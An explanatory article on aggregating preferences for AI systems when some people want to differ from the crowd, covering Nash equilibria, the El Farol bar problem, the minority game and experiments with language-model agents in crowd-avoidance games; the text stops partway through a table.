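# Can preference aggregation for AI settle when some people want to differ from the crowd?

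## What it means for aggregation to settle

Preference aggregation is the combining of many people's preferences into one result, as an election does. It matters in artificial intelligence because one system often has to serve people who want different things. Companies commonly train an assistant on comparisons, in which people see two responses and pick the better one. The company then fits a reward model, which gives each response a single score, to a large number of these picks. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) argues that when people disagree, fitting the scores aggregates their preferences, whether or not anyone chose the aggregation rule on purpose.

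Preferences that depend on what other people have are harder to aggregate. Suppose a company must choose either plain or ornate as the single default writing style for an assistant with 100 users. Thirty users want plain and twenty-five want ornate, whatever anyone else has. The remaining forty-five want whichever style most other users do not have. The company starts everyone on plain and takes a poll. Ornate wins by 70 votes to 30, so the company switches, and at the next poll plain wins by 75 to 25. The company will keep switching after every poll, even though nobody's tastes have changed.

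A preference, in the technical sense, is one person's ordering of the options from best to worst, with ties allowed. An aggregation rule takes many people's preferences and returns one choice, ranking, score or lottery. The company's rule is a majority vote. Such rules are the subject of social choice theory, the study of collective decision processes and procedures (List, 2013, *Social choice theory*). A fixed point is a result that stays the same after everyone has responded to it. The company's poll has none, because a plain result leads to an ornate one and an ornate result leads back to plain. The forty-five users who cause this are avoiders, who prefer the option that most others do not take. If they had been followers, who prefer the option that most others take, both styles would have been fixed points, because plain would have kept 75 votes and ornate 70.

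Part of the trouble is that the poll's question, "Plain or ornate?", is about only one person's part of the result, and an avoider can't answer it without knowing what everyone else has. A complete outcome is a full description of what everyone gets or does. A single default allows only two, "all 100 users have plain" and "all 100 users have ornate", and an avoider has no reason to prefer either, because both have the avoider writing like everyone else. If the company asks about complete outcomes, the avoiders declare a tie, the other users split 30 to 25, and plain wins and stays. But the avoiders gain nothing, because they want the rarer style, which a single default rules out.

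Social choice theorists often state options in this fuller way. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, retells an example by the economist Amartya Sen in which a prude and a lewd person disagree about a controversial book. The options are that the prude reads it, that the lewd person reads it, or that nobody does. These options let each person rank what happens to the other, which a choice between reading and not reading would not allow.

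### When people choose for themselves

If each user picks a style individually, the natural notion of a consistent result is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one per person, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. The 100 users are in equilibrium if 25 of the avoiders choose ornate and 20 choose plain, which gives each style exactly 50 users. Each avoider then shares a style with 49 others and differs from 50, so no avoider wants to switch. The users with fixed tastes also have the style they want.

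Each person in that example makes a pure choice, which picks one option for certain. An equilibrium in pure choices does not always exist. Suppose there are two users, a follower who wants to write like the other and an avoider who wants to write differently. Whatever styles they pick, one of them wants to change. They do have an equilibrium in mixed choices, which pick among the options with set probabilities. If both choose between two styles by tossing a fair coin, each gets their wish half the time, and neither can do better by changing their own odds.

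Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players, each with finitely many options, has at least one equilibrium, possibly in mixed choices. In the proof, one set of choices "counters" another if each person's choice in it is a best reply to what the others do in the other set. An equilibrium is a set of choices that counters itself, which makes it a fixed point.

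The second proof, which Nash (1951) gave in *Non-Cooperative Games*, is easier to picture. For each person and each option $a$, let $g_a$ be the amount that person would gain by switching to $a$ for certain, or zero if the switch would not help. Then raise the probability of the tempting options and rescale, so that an option with probability $c_a$ gets the new probability

$$c_a' = \frac{c_a + g_a}{1 + \sum_b g_b}.$$

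This adjustment is continuous and maps sets of mixed choices to sets of mixed choices, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one set unchanged. In that set, among the options a person actually uses, at least one does no better than that person's average, so its $g_a$ is zero. If any other option did better than the average, the denominator would exceed 1 and the probability of the option with zero $g_a$ would shrink. But the probabilities don't change, so no option does better than the average and nobody can gain by switching.

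The theorem requires only that each combination of choices have some payoff for each person, and that people value a mixed choice by its expected payoff. People can prefer one combination to another for any reason, so the theorem covers those who want to differ from the crowd, those who want to follow it, and those who want a neighbor to lose.

### Existence, uniqueness and reachability

Nash's theorem establishes that a consistent result, or fixed point, exists, but not that it is the only one or that the procedure people actually use will reach it. Aggregation settles only if there is a fixed point and the procedure reaches it.

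The 100 users have more than three trillion equilibria, because any 25 of the 45 avoiders can be the ones who take ornate. All of these are equally good for everyone, so the only problem is sorting out who takes which option. In other games, some equilibria are much worse than others. In one of Nash's own examples, two players each get 1 if they pick matching options and lose 10 if they do not. Both ways of matching are equilibria. Each player tossing a coin is also an equilibrium, because neither can do better by changing strategy alone, even though the average payoff is −4.5.

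Whether the users reach an equilibrium can depend on the order in which they move, even when the people, preferences and equilibria are the same. Suppose 75 users start on plain and 25 on ornate. If the 45 avoiders reconsider one at a time, 25 of them move to ornate, the count reaches 50 to 50, and everyone stops. If all 45 reconsider at once, they overshoot to 70 on ornate, then swing back to 75 on plain, repeating the company's original see-saw.

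Some equilibria are out of reach in a stronger sense. *A Note on Learnable Nash Equilibrium* (2026) calls an equilibrium learnable if it is locally stable under at least one process of short-sighted, payoff-improving adjustment. In a two-option matching game like Nash's, only the two pure equilibria are learnable. This is reassuring because the remaining equilibrium, in which players toss coins, is the bad one, but in other games a coin-tossing equilibrium may be the only one.

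Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, studied such a case in a game about wanting to differ. Ann, Bob and Carol each choose between two options. Ann wants to differ from Bob, Bob from Carol, and Carol from Ann. They cannot all get their wish, and the only equilibrium has each of them tossing a fair coin. Hart and Mas-Colell call a process of adjustment uncoupled if each person sees what the others do but adjusts without knowing the others' payoffs. They showed that no smooth uncoupled process can find the equilibrium both in this game and in every game close to it.

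A small change in Carol's payoffs can shift the equilibrium so that Ann's probability is 0.52 while Bob and Carol still toss fair coins. A process that finds equilibria must let Ann stay there. Ann does not know Carol's payoffs, so the process must also let Ann stay at 0.52 in the original game, where it is not an equilibrium. The same holds for any probability near one half, and for Bob and Carol. So when the other two toss fair coins, a player who deviates slightly does not move back. The diagonal entries of the matrix that describes small disturbances are therefore all zero. Its eigenvalues then sum to zero, so they cannot all have negative real parts, as stability would require.

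In a later paper, *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, the same two economists showed that people who experiment at random and remember the last two periods of play can reach a pure equilibrium with certainty in the long run, if one exists. The game of Ann, Bob and Carol has no pure equilibrium, so this guarantee does not apply to it.

For games in general, the question remains open. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) proves that in some games no adjustment process converges to the equilibria. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that the proof relies on a game with a numerical coincidence and on a demanding definition of convergence. In games without such coincidences, some processes always reach an equilibrium. One picks an equilibrium and moves straight toward it, but computing a single step then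 takes as much work as finding the equilibrium. Nobody has yet found a process that is quick to compute at every step and reaches an equilibrium in every game from every starting point.

Knowing everyone's payoffs does not remove the difficulty either. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding even a rough approximation to an equilibrium can take longer than polynomial time once there are enough players. The result assumes PPAD-ETH, an unproved hypothesis about a class of search problems that includes computing fixed points. All of this concerns the hardest games, though, and a game full of avoiders can still be easy, as the example of the 100 users shows.

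### Three kinds of preference against the crowd

Wanting to differ from other people can mean at least three things:

- Against what others choose: "I want the style that most other users do not have."
- Against how well others do: "I want my rival's assistant to be worse than mine."
- Against what the group decides: "Whichever style the vote picks, I want the other one."

Suppose plain wins a vote against ornate and a user objects. The user may want to stand out, to spite a rival who likes plain, or to defy the vote. A poll may record the same click for all three motives, but they lead to different preferences when the facts change. If most people then switch their own settings to ornate, the person who wants to stand out now wants plain, while the person who defies the vote still wants ornate.

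The difference matters because an aggregation rule needs rankings as input. An avoider can rank complete outcomes before anyone votes, and so can a person who wants a rival to do badly. No outcome will please two people who each want the other to do badly, but a rule can still weigh their rankings like any others. A spoiler, who prefers the reverse of whatever the group decides, has no ranking to submit until the rule returns a result, which it cannot do without the rankings.

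### One chooser or many delegates

In these situations, one AI system may choose for everyone, as with the default writing style, or many AI delegates may each choose for one person, as when everyone has an assistant that books restaurants or negotiates prices.

Delegates respond to one another, so their results are equilibria at best. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu et al. (2026) study AI advisors, coaches and delegates in three-person negotiations and stress that one participant's use of AI changes what the other two can get. A delegate will usually know its own user's wishes but see only the other delegates' behavior, which is close to the condition Hart and Mas-Colell call uncoupled. Delegates that all react to the same news at the same moment may also overshoot, as the 45 avoiders did.

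A central chooser can assign people to options. It could give ornate to 25 of the avoiders and plain to the other 20, and be done in one step. For Ann, Bob and Carol, it could satisfy two of the three each day and rotate who misses out, so that each gets their wish two-thirds of the time instead of half. It can do this only if it is allowed to treat people differently, which a single default forbids. Halpern and colleagues describe work on assistants that keep several policies, or ways of responding, and match each user to one of them.

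How much the power to assign is worth depends on the game, and it can be worth a lot. Mitsche, Saad and Saia (2013), in *The Power of Mediation in an Extended El Farol Game*, analyzed a large population deciding whether to go to a bar that is unpleasant when it is too full and also when it is too empty. In one instance of their model, staying home costs each person 1. Going costs 2.1 if the bar is empty, nothing if 90% of people go, and 1 if everyone goes. Their formulas then give these average costs per person:

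| Who decides | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Each person alone, at the best Nash equilibrium | 1 |
| A mediator who can only give private advice | 0.175 |
| A central chooser who can assign people | 0.1 |

The central chooser keeps a tenth of the people at home and sends the rest. The mediator tries to do the same, but people are free to ignore its advice, and anyone it tells to stay home would rather join a pleasant crowd. So one time in twelve it tells everybody to stay home. A person told to stay then cannot know whether the bar is pleasant or empty, and the risk that it is empty makes going exactly as bad on average as staying home. Advice that people have reason to follow in this way is a correlated equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled processes can converge to correlated equilibria even though they cannot be relied on to find Nash equilibria, so delegates may achieve some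 of this coordination without a mediator.

The central chooser has its own weakness, because it has to learn what people want by asking them. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, treat an AI system that decides for many people as a mechanism, a function from everyone's reported preferences to a lottery over results. They prove that a mechanism is strategyproof, meaning nobody can do better by misreporting, exactly when it always gives each person their favorite item from a menu that depends only on other people's reports. In their model, a person's utility depends on what the system does in one context at a time. A wish to have what few other users have has no obvious place in such a report, so the chooser could run a strategyproof mechanism and never learn of it.

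## When everyone wants to avoid the crowd

People who choose for themselves can act on a wish to avoid the crowd without reporting it to anyone. In the simplest case, everyone has this wish. Economists and physicists have studied this case since the 1990s, mainly through a story about a bar and a simpler game based on it. Both have many fixed points. Whether people reach one depends on who moves when and on what they learn from past rounds.

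### The El Farol bar

El Farol is a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico, that used to offer Irish music on Thursday nights. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994), the economist Brian Arthur turned it into a problem about 100 people who each decide every week whether to go. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 turn up. They can't consult one another, and they know only how many people came in past weeks. Each person goes only if they expect fewer than 60 people to come.

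Suppose everybody relies on the same forecast. If the forecast is 40, all 100 go. If it is 80, nobody goes. Either way, the forecast is wrong because people believed it. Attendance drops from 100 to 0 as the forecast rises past 60, so it is never 60, the only value at which the two could match.

Mixed choices fill this gap. If everybody expects about 60 people, going and staying look equally good, so people may as well choose at random. If each goes with probability 0.6, about 60 come and the forecast is right on average. In *El Farol Revisited*, Böhm replies to Arthur that unbiased forecasts do exist when indifferent people randomize.

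In *Three Essays on Bounded Rationality and Individual Learning in Repeated Games*, Whitehead (2008) proves that there is exactly one equilibrium in which everybody randomizes between going to the bar and staying home, and that they all go with the same probability. People randomize only if going is worth as much to them, on average, as staying home, so in this equilibrium they are no better off on average than if the bar didn't exist. If a night at home is halfway in value between a good night out and a bad one, the bar is too full nearly half the time.

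In Whitehead's version 60 people still fit comfortably, and any arrangement in which exactly 60 go is a pure equilibrium, because none of the 60 wants to leave and none of the other 40 wants to be the 61st. Each of these is a Pareto improvement on the equilibrium in which everybody mixes, since 60 people do better and 40 do no worse. But there are about $1.4 \times 10^{28}$ ways to pick the 60, and the people have no way to agree on one.

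Arthur simulated people who learn by trial and error, because he did not expect anyone to compute an equilibrium. He made a pool of several dozen forecasting rules and gave each simulated person a random subset (6, 12 or 23, say). If attendance over the last five weeks was 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35, the rule "same as last week" gives 35, "the mirror image of last week around 50" gives 65, and "same as five weeks ago" gives 76. Each person acts on whichever of their rules has been most accurate so far, and updates the rules' accuracy scores after learning the new attendance.

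Mean attendance converged to 60 in every experiment. Regular cycles soon disappeared, because people who used a cycle to predict a crowd stayed home, which broke the cycle. On average, 40% of the rules in use forecast more than 60 people and 60% forecast fewer. According to Arthur, this balance corrects itself. If 70% of the rules in use forecast a crowd for a while, only about 30 people would come, which would raise the scores of the rules that forecast about 30 and bring people back. The result requires some variety among the rules, since all 100 people would go every week if every rule forecast fewer than 60.

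Attendance kept moving above and below 60 even after its average settled, and the rules in use kept changing for as long as the simulation ran. Arthur compares this to a forest whose contours stay the same while the trees change.

### Five players and two sides

*Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (Challet and Zhang, 1997) simplified the bar problem into what became known as the minority game. An odd number of players each choose side A or side B at the same time, and everyone on the smaller side wins a point. The odd number rules out ties.

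Five players are few enough to check every case. Each has two options, so there are $2^5 = 32$ possible outcomes:

| Split | Number of outcomes | Winners | Who would gain by moving alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 2 | 0 | All five |
| 4 to 1 | 10 | 1 | The four losers |
| 3 to 2 | 20 | 2 | Nobody |

The pure equilibria are the 20 outcomes that split 3 to 2. At 5 to 0, anyone who moves becomes a minority of one and wins. At 4 to 1, a loser who moves makes the split 3 to 2 and wins. At 3 to 2, no one gains by moving. A winner who moves joins what is now a side of four and loses, and a loser who moves still loses because the side they join grows from two players to three. Kets (2007), in *The minority game*, gives the general rule that with $2k+1$ players, a set of pure choices is an equilibrium exactly when one side has $k$ players. There are $2\binom{2k+1}{k}$ such sets, or about $4 \times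 10^{29}$ for 101 players.

These equilibria are weaker than those of the bar. Someone who stays home from El Farol would be worse off as the 61st guest, but a loser in a 3 to 2 split would be no worse off on the other side. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol are on A and lose, while Dan and Eve are on B and win. If Carol moves to B out of boredom, she still loses, but Dan and Eve now lose too, and Ann and Bob win. The split is still 3 to 2, so the number of winners is stable even when the winners change.

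Suppose all five start on A and move only if they expect to gain. If they take turns, the first player to move goes to B and wins, the second does the same, and the split is 3 to 2. Nobody else would gain by moving, so play stops. If all five reconsider at once, they overshoot as the 45 avoiders did. They all switch back and forth between A and B forever, and nobody wins in any round.

The five could also toss fair coins. This is an equilibrium too, since both sides are then equally likely to be the smaller one, and Kets notes that it is the only equilibrium in which all players mix in the same way. The average number of winners is

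$$\frac{2 \times 0 + 10 \times 1 + 20 \times 2}{32} = 1.5625,$$

compared with 2 at a pure equilibrium. Coins waste almost half a point per round because 12 of the 32 outcomes are too lopsided.

There are also equilibria in which some players choose at random and others don't. If two players always pick A and two always pick B, the fifth loses whatever they choose, because the side they join becomes the majority. Their choice decides which pair wins each round. If one player always picks A, one always picks B and the other three toss coins, an average of 1.75 players win each round. The two with fixed choices each win half the time, and the three who toss coins each win a quarter of the time.

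### Why one-at-a-time moves must stop

The five players stopped when they took turns because the minority game is a congestion game, in which the payoff from an option depends only on how many people use it. Robert Rosenthal described this type of game in 1973, and Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley showed in 1996 that every congestion game is a potential game. In a potential game, each arrangement of players has a single number, called the potential. Whenever one person moves, the potential changes by exactly as much as that person's own payoff.

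For two sides the potential is easy to write down. Let $f(n)$ be the payoff to each person on a side with $n$ people, and let $n_A$ and $n_B$ be the numbers on the two sides. Then the potential is

$$\Phi = \sum_{n=1}^{n_A} f(n) + \sum_{n=1}^{n_B} f(n).$$

When someone moves from A to B, the first sum loses its last term, $f(n_A)$, which is what the mover used to get. The second sum gains the term $f(n_B+1)$, which is what the mover gets now. So the change in $\Phi$ is the mover's gain.

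In the five-player game, $f(1)$ and $f(2)$ are 1, and $f(n)$ is 0 for larger $n$. The potential is 2 when the players split 5 to 0, 3 when they split 4 to 1, and 4 when they split 3 to 2. Each move that helps the mover raises the potential by 1, and its maximum is 4.

The same reasoning works for any number of people and options. Each self-interested move raises the potential, so no arrangement can come up twice. Since there are only finitely many arrangements, the moves must stop, and they can stop only at a pure equilibrium. This is true wherever people start and in whatever order they take turns. In a minority game with 1,001 players who all begin on one side, for example, play stops after 500 moves.

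The 45 avoiders who choose between plain and ornate writing are also in a congestion game, if we treat the 55 users with fixed tastes as background. Ann, Bob and Carol in Hart and Mas-Colell's game are not, because Ann wants to differ from Bob in particular. Ann's payoff therefore depends on who makes each choice, not just how many do, and the players' moves can cycle. Adding followers can also leave a game without a potential function, since a game between one follower and one avoider has no pure equilibrium.

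The guarantee depends on people moving one at a time. When all five players leave A together, each expects a gain that the others' moves wipe out, and the potential stays at 2. But players can settle without taking strict turns if each one who would gain by moving does so only with some fixed probability, say one in five, and otherwise waits. Sooner or later the right number will move, and once the split is 3 to 2 nobody wants to move again. Even a small chance of waiting is enough, and the players don't need to communicate. This rule would be easy to build into AI delegates that all receive the same news at the same time.

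### Players who learn from the record

People in a repeated game may look for patterns in past results instead of reacting only to the latest count. Challet and Zhang built this into their game, where players see only which side won each of the last $M$ rounds. A strategy is a table that gives the side to pick after each of the $2^M$ possible histories. With a memory of three rounds, there are 8 histories and $2^8 = 256$ possible strategies. Part of one table might read "after A, A, B, pick A; after A, B, A, pick B."

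Each player receives a few strategies at random and keeps them throughout. After every round, the player gives a point to each strategy that picked the winning side, including those they did not use. They follow the strategy with the most points in the next round, and no rule requires them to cooperate.

*Minority Games* (Yeung and Zhang, 2008) describes the standard way to measure how well the group does. Let $A$ be the difference between the numbers of people on the two sides in a round. Over time neither side is favored, so $A$ averages zero, and its variance $\sigma^2$ is the average of $A^2$. Physicists call this variance the volatility. When it is low, the splits are more even and more people win. Physicists usually divide it by the number of players $N$, so that choosing sides by coin toss scores exactly 1 whatever the size of the group. For five players, a 3 to 2 split every round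 scores 0.2, and all five switching sides together every round scores 5.

Savit, Manuca and Riolo, in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, ran this game with between 11 and 1,001 players, most often for 10,000 rounds, and gave each player two strategies. They found that $\sigma^2/N$ depends on memory and group size almost entirely through one ratio,

$$\alpha = \frac{2^M}{N},$$

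the number of possible histories divided by the number of players. When the ratio is small, the players do much worse than if they tossed coins. As it grows, volatility falls below the coin-toss level, reaches a minimum, and then climbs slowly back toward 1.

Savit and colleagues placed the minimum near 0.5. Yeung and Zhang say the behavior changes at 0.3374, which agrees with a formula Kets reports, half the number of strategies per player minus 0.66. Simulations locate the point only roughly, because each extra round of memory doubles the number of histories and therefore the ratio. With 101 players, memories of four, five and six rounds give ratios of 0.16, 0.32 and 0.63, and six rounds did best. Players can do better than coin tosses before the ratio reaches the minimum, and *Self-organization, resources and strategies in a minority game* puts the crossing point at about 0.2.

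Savit and colleagues also explain why short memories do so badly. The first time a given history comes up, such as "A, A, B", the players split more or less at random. Suppose B wins narrowly. Every strategy that picks B after this history gains a point. When the history comes up again, a player will tend to pick B if either of their two strategies does, and only about a quarter of players hold two strategies that both pick A. So roughly three quarters of the group pick B, and B loses heavily. In a group of 101, about 25 players win when 50 could have. This evens out the points, so the third occurrence is close to random again, and the pattern repeats. The five players who all left A together overshot in the same way, but here the overshoot happens separately for each history.

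With more histories, players can spread out. Two strategies produce substantially different behavior only if they prescribe different choices for at least half of the histories. According to Kets, the number of strategies that differ this much grows as $2^M$, far more slowly than the total number of strategies, which is why the turning point depends on the ratio of $2^M$ to $N$. Near that point, groups of players end up on opposing strategies, and their choices roughly cancel out. Kets finds the same pairing in experiments by Reinhard Selten and colleagues, in which people chose between two roads. Some changed roads after a jam, while others stayed because they expected the first group to change. When the ratio is very large, the players hardly coordinate, and the result is close to that of tossing coins.

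The change at 0.34 also affects what players can learn from past results. Challet and Marsili show in *Phase Transition and Symmetry Breaking in the Minority Game* that below this value both sides win equally often, and above it the history helps predict the winner. Savit and colleagues checked the crowded case with 101 players and a memory of four rounds. After any given run of four results, A and B were equally likely to win next. Runs of five results did help predict the next winner, but players with a memory of four couldn't use them. Competition had removed every pattern the players could see, yet their collective result was still worse than chance.

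Players also tend to do worse when each has more strategies to choose from. Challet and Zhang gave 1,001 players between two and nine strategies each and found that average success fell as the number of strategies rose. Players with more strategies switched more often, and those who switched more often won less. This fits the formula, since each extra strategy per player raises the ratio at which the group does best.

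Even at the best ratio, the players do not reach a pure equilibrium. Kets traces this to a small error in how they keep score. When five players split 3 to 2, each of the three losers sees that the other side won and credits the strategies that picked it. But if a loser had followed such a strategy, that side would have had three players and lost. Players therefore give unused strategies points that those strategies could not have earned in play, and keep abandoning strategies that were doing as well as any other. Kets explains that the error persists however many players there are, even though each person is a tiny fraction of a large group. When players allow for their own effect on the result, they converge to a pure equilibrium.

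Some randomness in players' choices is a partial remedy, even if the error remains. If players usually follow their best-scoring strategy but sometimes pick another, volatility falls in the crowded range and stays the same elsewhere. Kets says the randomness curbs overreaction.

These results come from artificial players with fixed tables, so they do not show how a more capable reasoner would behave. Capability alone may not help. Mori and Johnson (2026) found in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* that small groups of language-model agents often shared a limited resource less well than if they had tossed coins.

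### Regular goers and regular stayers

Whitehead revisited the bar problem with a simpler kind of learner, who knows nothing about past attendance and remembers only how their own evenings turned out. The model, which comes from the economists Ido Erev and Alvin Roth, works as if each person kept an urn of green and red balls. Every Thursday they draw a ball, go to the bar if it is green, and stay at home if it is red. They then put the ball back and add more of the same color in proportion to how good the evening was.

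Suppose a good night at the bar adds three balls, a night at home two, and a bad night at the bar one. Someone who starts with ten balls of each color and has a good night at the bar ends up with 13 green and 10 red, so their chance of going next week rises from 50% to about 57%. Later evenings change the odds less, because three new balls make little difference to an urn that already holds thousands.

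Whitehead proves that such people reach a pure equilibrium with probability one in the long run. Two feedback loops sort the population into those who always go to the bar and those who almost never do. Regulars usually find the bar pleasant, which makes them more likely to return. Occasional visitors come on top of the regulars, so their arrival often makes the bar too full, and they learn to stay at home.

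The proof also relies on the potential. Since the steps shrink over time, the random path of the urns comes to resemble a smooth average path. The potential rises along this path until the path reaches one of finitely many rest points. The slightest disturbance pushes people away from rest points that are not equilibria and from equilibria in which anyone mixes, so Whitehead rules these out, leaving only the pure equilibria.

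Whitehead's result does not conflict with Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem about uncoupled processes. The learners know nothing about other people's payoffs, but they only have to succeed in one type of game. They also avoid the scoring error of the minority game, because they learn only from evenings they actually experienced, and a visitor's own presence is already counted in the bar's attendance.

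About 60 people come on average in both Arthur's and Whitehead's populations, but the outcomes for individuals are very different. Arthur's simulated customers keep changing their rules forever, while Whitehead's end up as 60 regulars and 40 people who have stopped coming.

It is less clear how well sorting describes real people. The theorem covers only the limit, not how many rounds it takes to get close. Kets reviews experiments on entering markets and choosing roads, and reports that total numbers often come remarkably close to equilibrium even though individuals mostly do not play equilibrium strategies. More information does not reliably help. In one set of experiments, people who could see what everyone else had done sometimes earned less.

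### Who takes the losing side

The potential guarantees that five players who take turns will stop at a 3 to 2 split, but it doesn't determine which three will lose. If all start on A, the first two to move win, and they keep winning as long as nobody else moves. Any of the five would like to be one of those two. Kets points out that no pure equilibrium is better for everyone than another and none stands out as the obvious choice, so players who can't talk have no basis for picking one. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, likewise observe that when AI agents crowd onto the winning side, nothing in a single round determines which of them should give way.

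Luck has lasting effects in the version with strategies and memory too. Challet and Zhang followed the best and worst of 1,001 players and found that the gap between them grew steadily, so players who had fallen behind mostly stayed behind. All strategies earned about the same in the long run, but the unlucky players had a bad combination of them or used them at the wrong times.

Repeated play gives people a way to share the losses. Chong and colleagues note that agents who rotate, or who randomize privately, earn the same on average. The two methods are not equally efficient, as the five-player game shows:

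| How the five play | Average winners per round | How often each player wins |
|---|---|---|
| Same 3 to 2 split every round | 2 | Two players always, three never |
| Everyone tosses a fair coin | 1.56 | 31% each |
| One always on A, one always on B, three toss coins | 1.75 | 50% for the first two, 25% for the others |
| 3 to 2 split, with the winning pair rotating | 2 | 40% each |

Rotation is as efficient as a fixed split and as equal as the coins. It is also stable in each round, because every arrangement in the rotation is a pure equilibrium. But it needs a schedule that all five know and accept, and the learning processes described above do not produce one. It also depends on the losers' goodwill, since a loser who ignores the schedule gives up nothing in that round and takes away both winners' points.

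At the bar, 60 people could go each week on a rota, so that everyone goes three weeks in five. That seems fair if they all enjoy the music equally. If some love it and others barely notice it, equal turns give evenings to people who get little from them. Charging a price would instead favour the people willing to pay most. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos, 2026) models a bar that learns to raise its prices when it expects a crowd. But people who can't afford to go may prefer the rota. Both systems let in the same number of people, so a preference for avoiding crowds gives no reason to choose between them.

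## How language-model agents behave in crowd-avoidance games

The players in the bar problem and the minority game could spread out because they differed. Challet and Zhang gave the players different strategies, and each of Whitehead's bar-goers learned from their own experience. People who leave such choices to AI delegates may lose this variety, because many of the delegates will be copies of one model given the same news.

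### Why copies struggle to differ

Suppose two copies of a model must pick different options and can't communicate. If the model is deterministic and both copies get the same prompt, they always pick the same option and fail. If the model picks A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, the copies differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most one half. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove that with $K$ options the limit is $1 - 1/K$, which the copies reach only by picking every option with equal probability. Better reasoning doesn't raise the limit, because it changes both copies' choice probabilities in the same way.

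Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how often pairs give the same answer. In November 2025 they asked 16 models and 301 people to name a city, a color, a month and nine other things. Some had only to give a valid answer, some had to match an unseen partner, and some had to differ from one. Each model answered every question 50 times under each instruction. The pairs gave the same answer this often:

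| Instruction | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name anything | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Match your partner | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differ from your partner | 4% | 27% | 8% |

Copies of a language model give the same answer more often than people do, whether the goal is to match or to differ. When the goal was to differ, agreement ranged from 11% for DeepSeek-R1 to 93% for Gemma 3 27B. Most of the models understood the task and often wrote in their reasoning about picking something obscure, but two copies that both look for an obscure city can easily pick the same one. Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy lowered agreement by only two percentage points.

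Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, also told models that they faced copies of themselves. They tested 13 models in single-round games with two to ten options. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst possible result to 1 for the best, with 0 equal to the worst equilibrium in which both players follow the same strategy. When the game rewarded differing, several smaller models scored below −0.5, though they scored above 0 when it rewarded matching. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 when the game rewarded differing. Two copies that choose with the same probabilities could not do that well, so something must have distinguished them, possibly that one played as Player 1 and the other as Player 2.

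Yuan and colleagues show that different names can be enough to let two otherwise identical agents coordinate. In their task, two agents running Qwen3.5-35B have ten steps to collect eight targets, such as colored balls, and an agent gets a target only if the other doesn't reach for it in the same step. The prompt asked each agent to work out a division of labor from what both could see. With identical prompts and no randomness in the model's output, the agents finished 0.7% of 150 attempts. When the only difference was that one was called A0 and the other A1, they finished 92.7%. Under an ordinary prompt without the instruction to divide the work, even agents labeled "Leader" and "Follower" never finished.

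Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, helped the unnamed agents much less. They finished about 11% of attempts at the highest setting. Two agents picking uniformly at random among the remaining balls would finish about 98% of attempts in time. Enough randomness could therefore separate the copies, but raising the temperature did not provide it.

### Crowds of agents at bars and on roads

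In a repeated game, agents can also learn from earlier rounds. Mori and Johnson ran 43 versions of the El Farol problem, each with three or four agents and 30 to 100 rounds. They told the agents the number of players, the capacity, the payoffs and recent attendance. With four agents and two places, agents that decided by coin toss would overfill the bar in 31.25% of rounds. Smaller models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku overfilled it in 53.8%, and larger ones such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 72.5%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size, because the runs also differed in the personalities assigned in the prompts and in how the agents randomized.

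In some runs, all the agents were avoiders, prompted to be contrarians who like to do the opposite of what most people will do. With three agents and room for one at the bar, they overfilled it in 70% of rounds, compared with 25.9% for agents that each go at random one time in three. Mori and Johnson suggest that after a crowded round, each contrarian expected the others to stay away, so it went. Agents with a cautious personality overfilled the bar in 25% of rounds.

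A larger group got closer to the right number in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025). The researchers placed 20 copies of GPT-4o on a grid around a bar that became uncomfortable once 12 agents were inside, and ran the simulation ten times for 1,000 steps. The agents could send messages to their neighbors. Attendance settled slightly above 12 in every run. When the bar became crowded, the share of agents inside who stayed put at each step fell from 76.5% to 42.4%. These copies were less alike than those in the other studies, since they started in different places and built up different memories. The prompt gave them no goal, and the researchers did not compare them with random agents, so the result is weak evidence of how well delegates pursue a wish to avoid crowds.

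Agents can do worse when they see more of what others do. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) ran an El Farol game with ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, and a bar with room for 70% of them. Each run lasted 20 rounds, with 12 runs per setting. Each agent knew its own record and a summary of the last round, and could also see the past choices of zero to nine other agents, depending on the setting. Total payoffs tended to fall as agents saw more. Agents avoided the choices they had just seen their peers make, and when many did this at once, attendance swung back and forth.

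The agents' performance also depended on which others they could observe. With the number of observation links fixed at 40, they did worst when they formed two tightly connected groups joined by a single bridge. But the study covers one small model and one crowd-avoidance game, which Ilami and Heydari adjusted to make attendance fluctuate because the agents all stayed at home under simpler settings.

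A single sentence can decide whether a large group balances. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads every day for 60 days. A trip takes 20 minutes plus up to 80 more, depending on the share of drivers on the road. An even split gives an average of 60 minutes, and coin tosses give 60.8. Every agent knew its own last five trips, and the researchers varied what else it saw, with ten runs for each version:

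| Extra information each day | Average trip |
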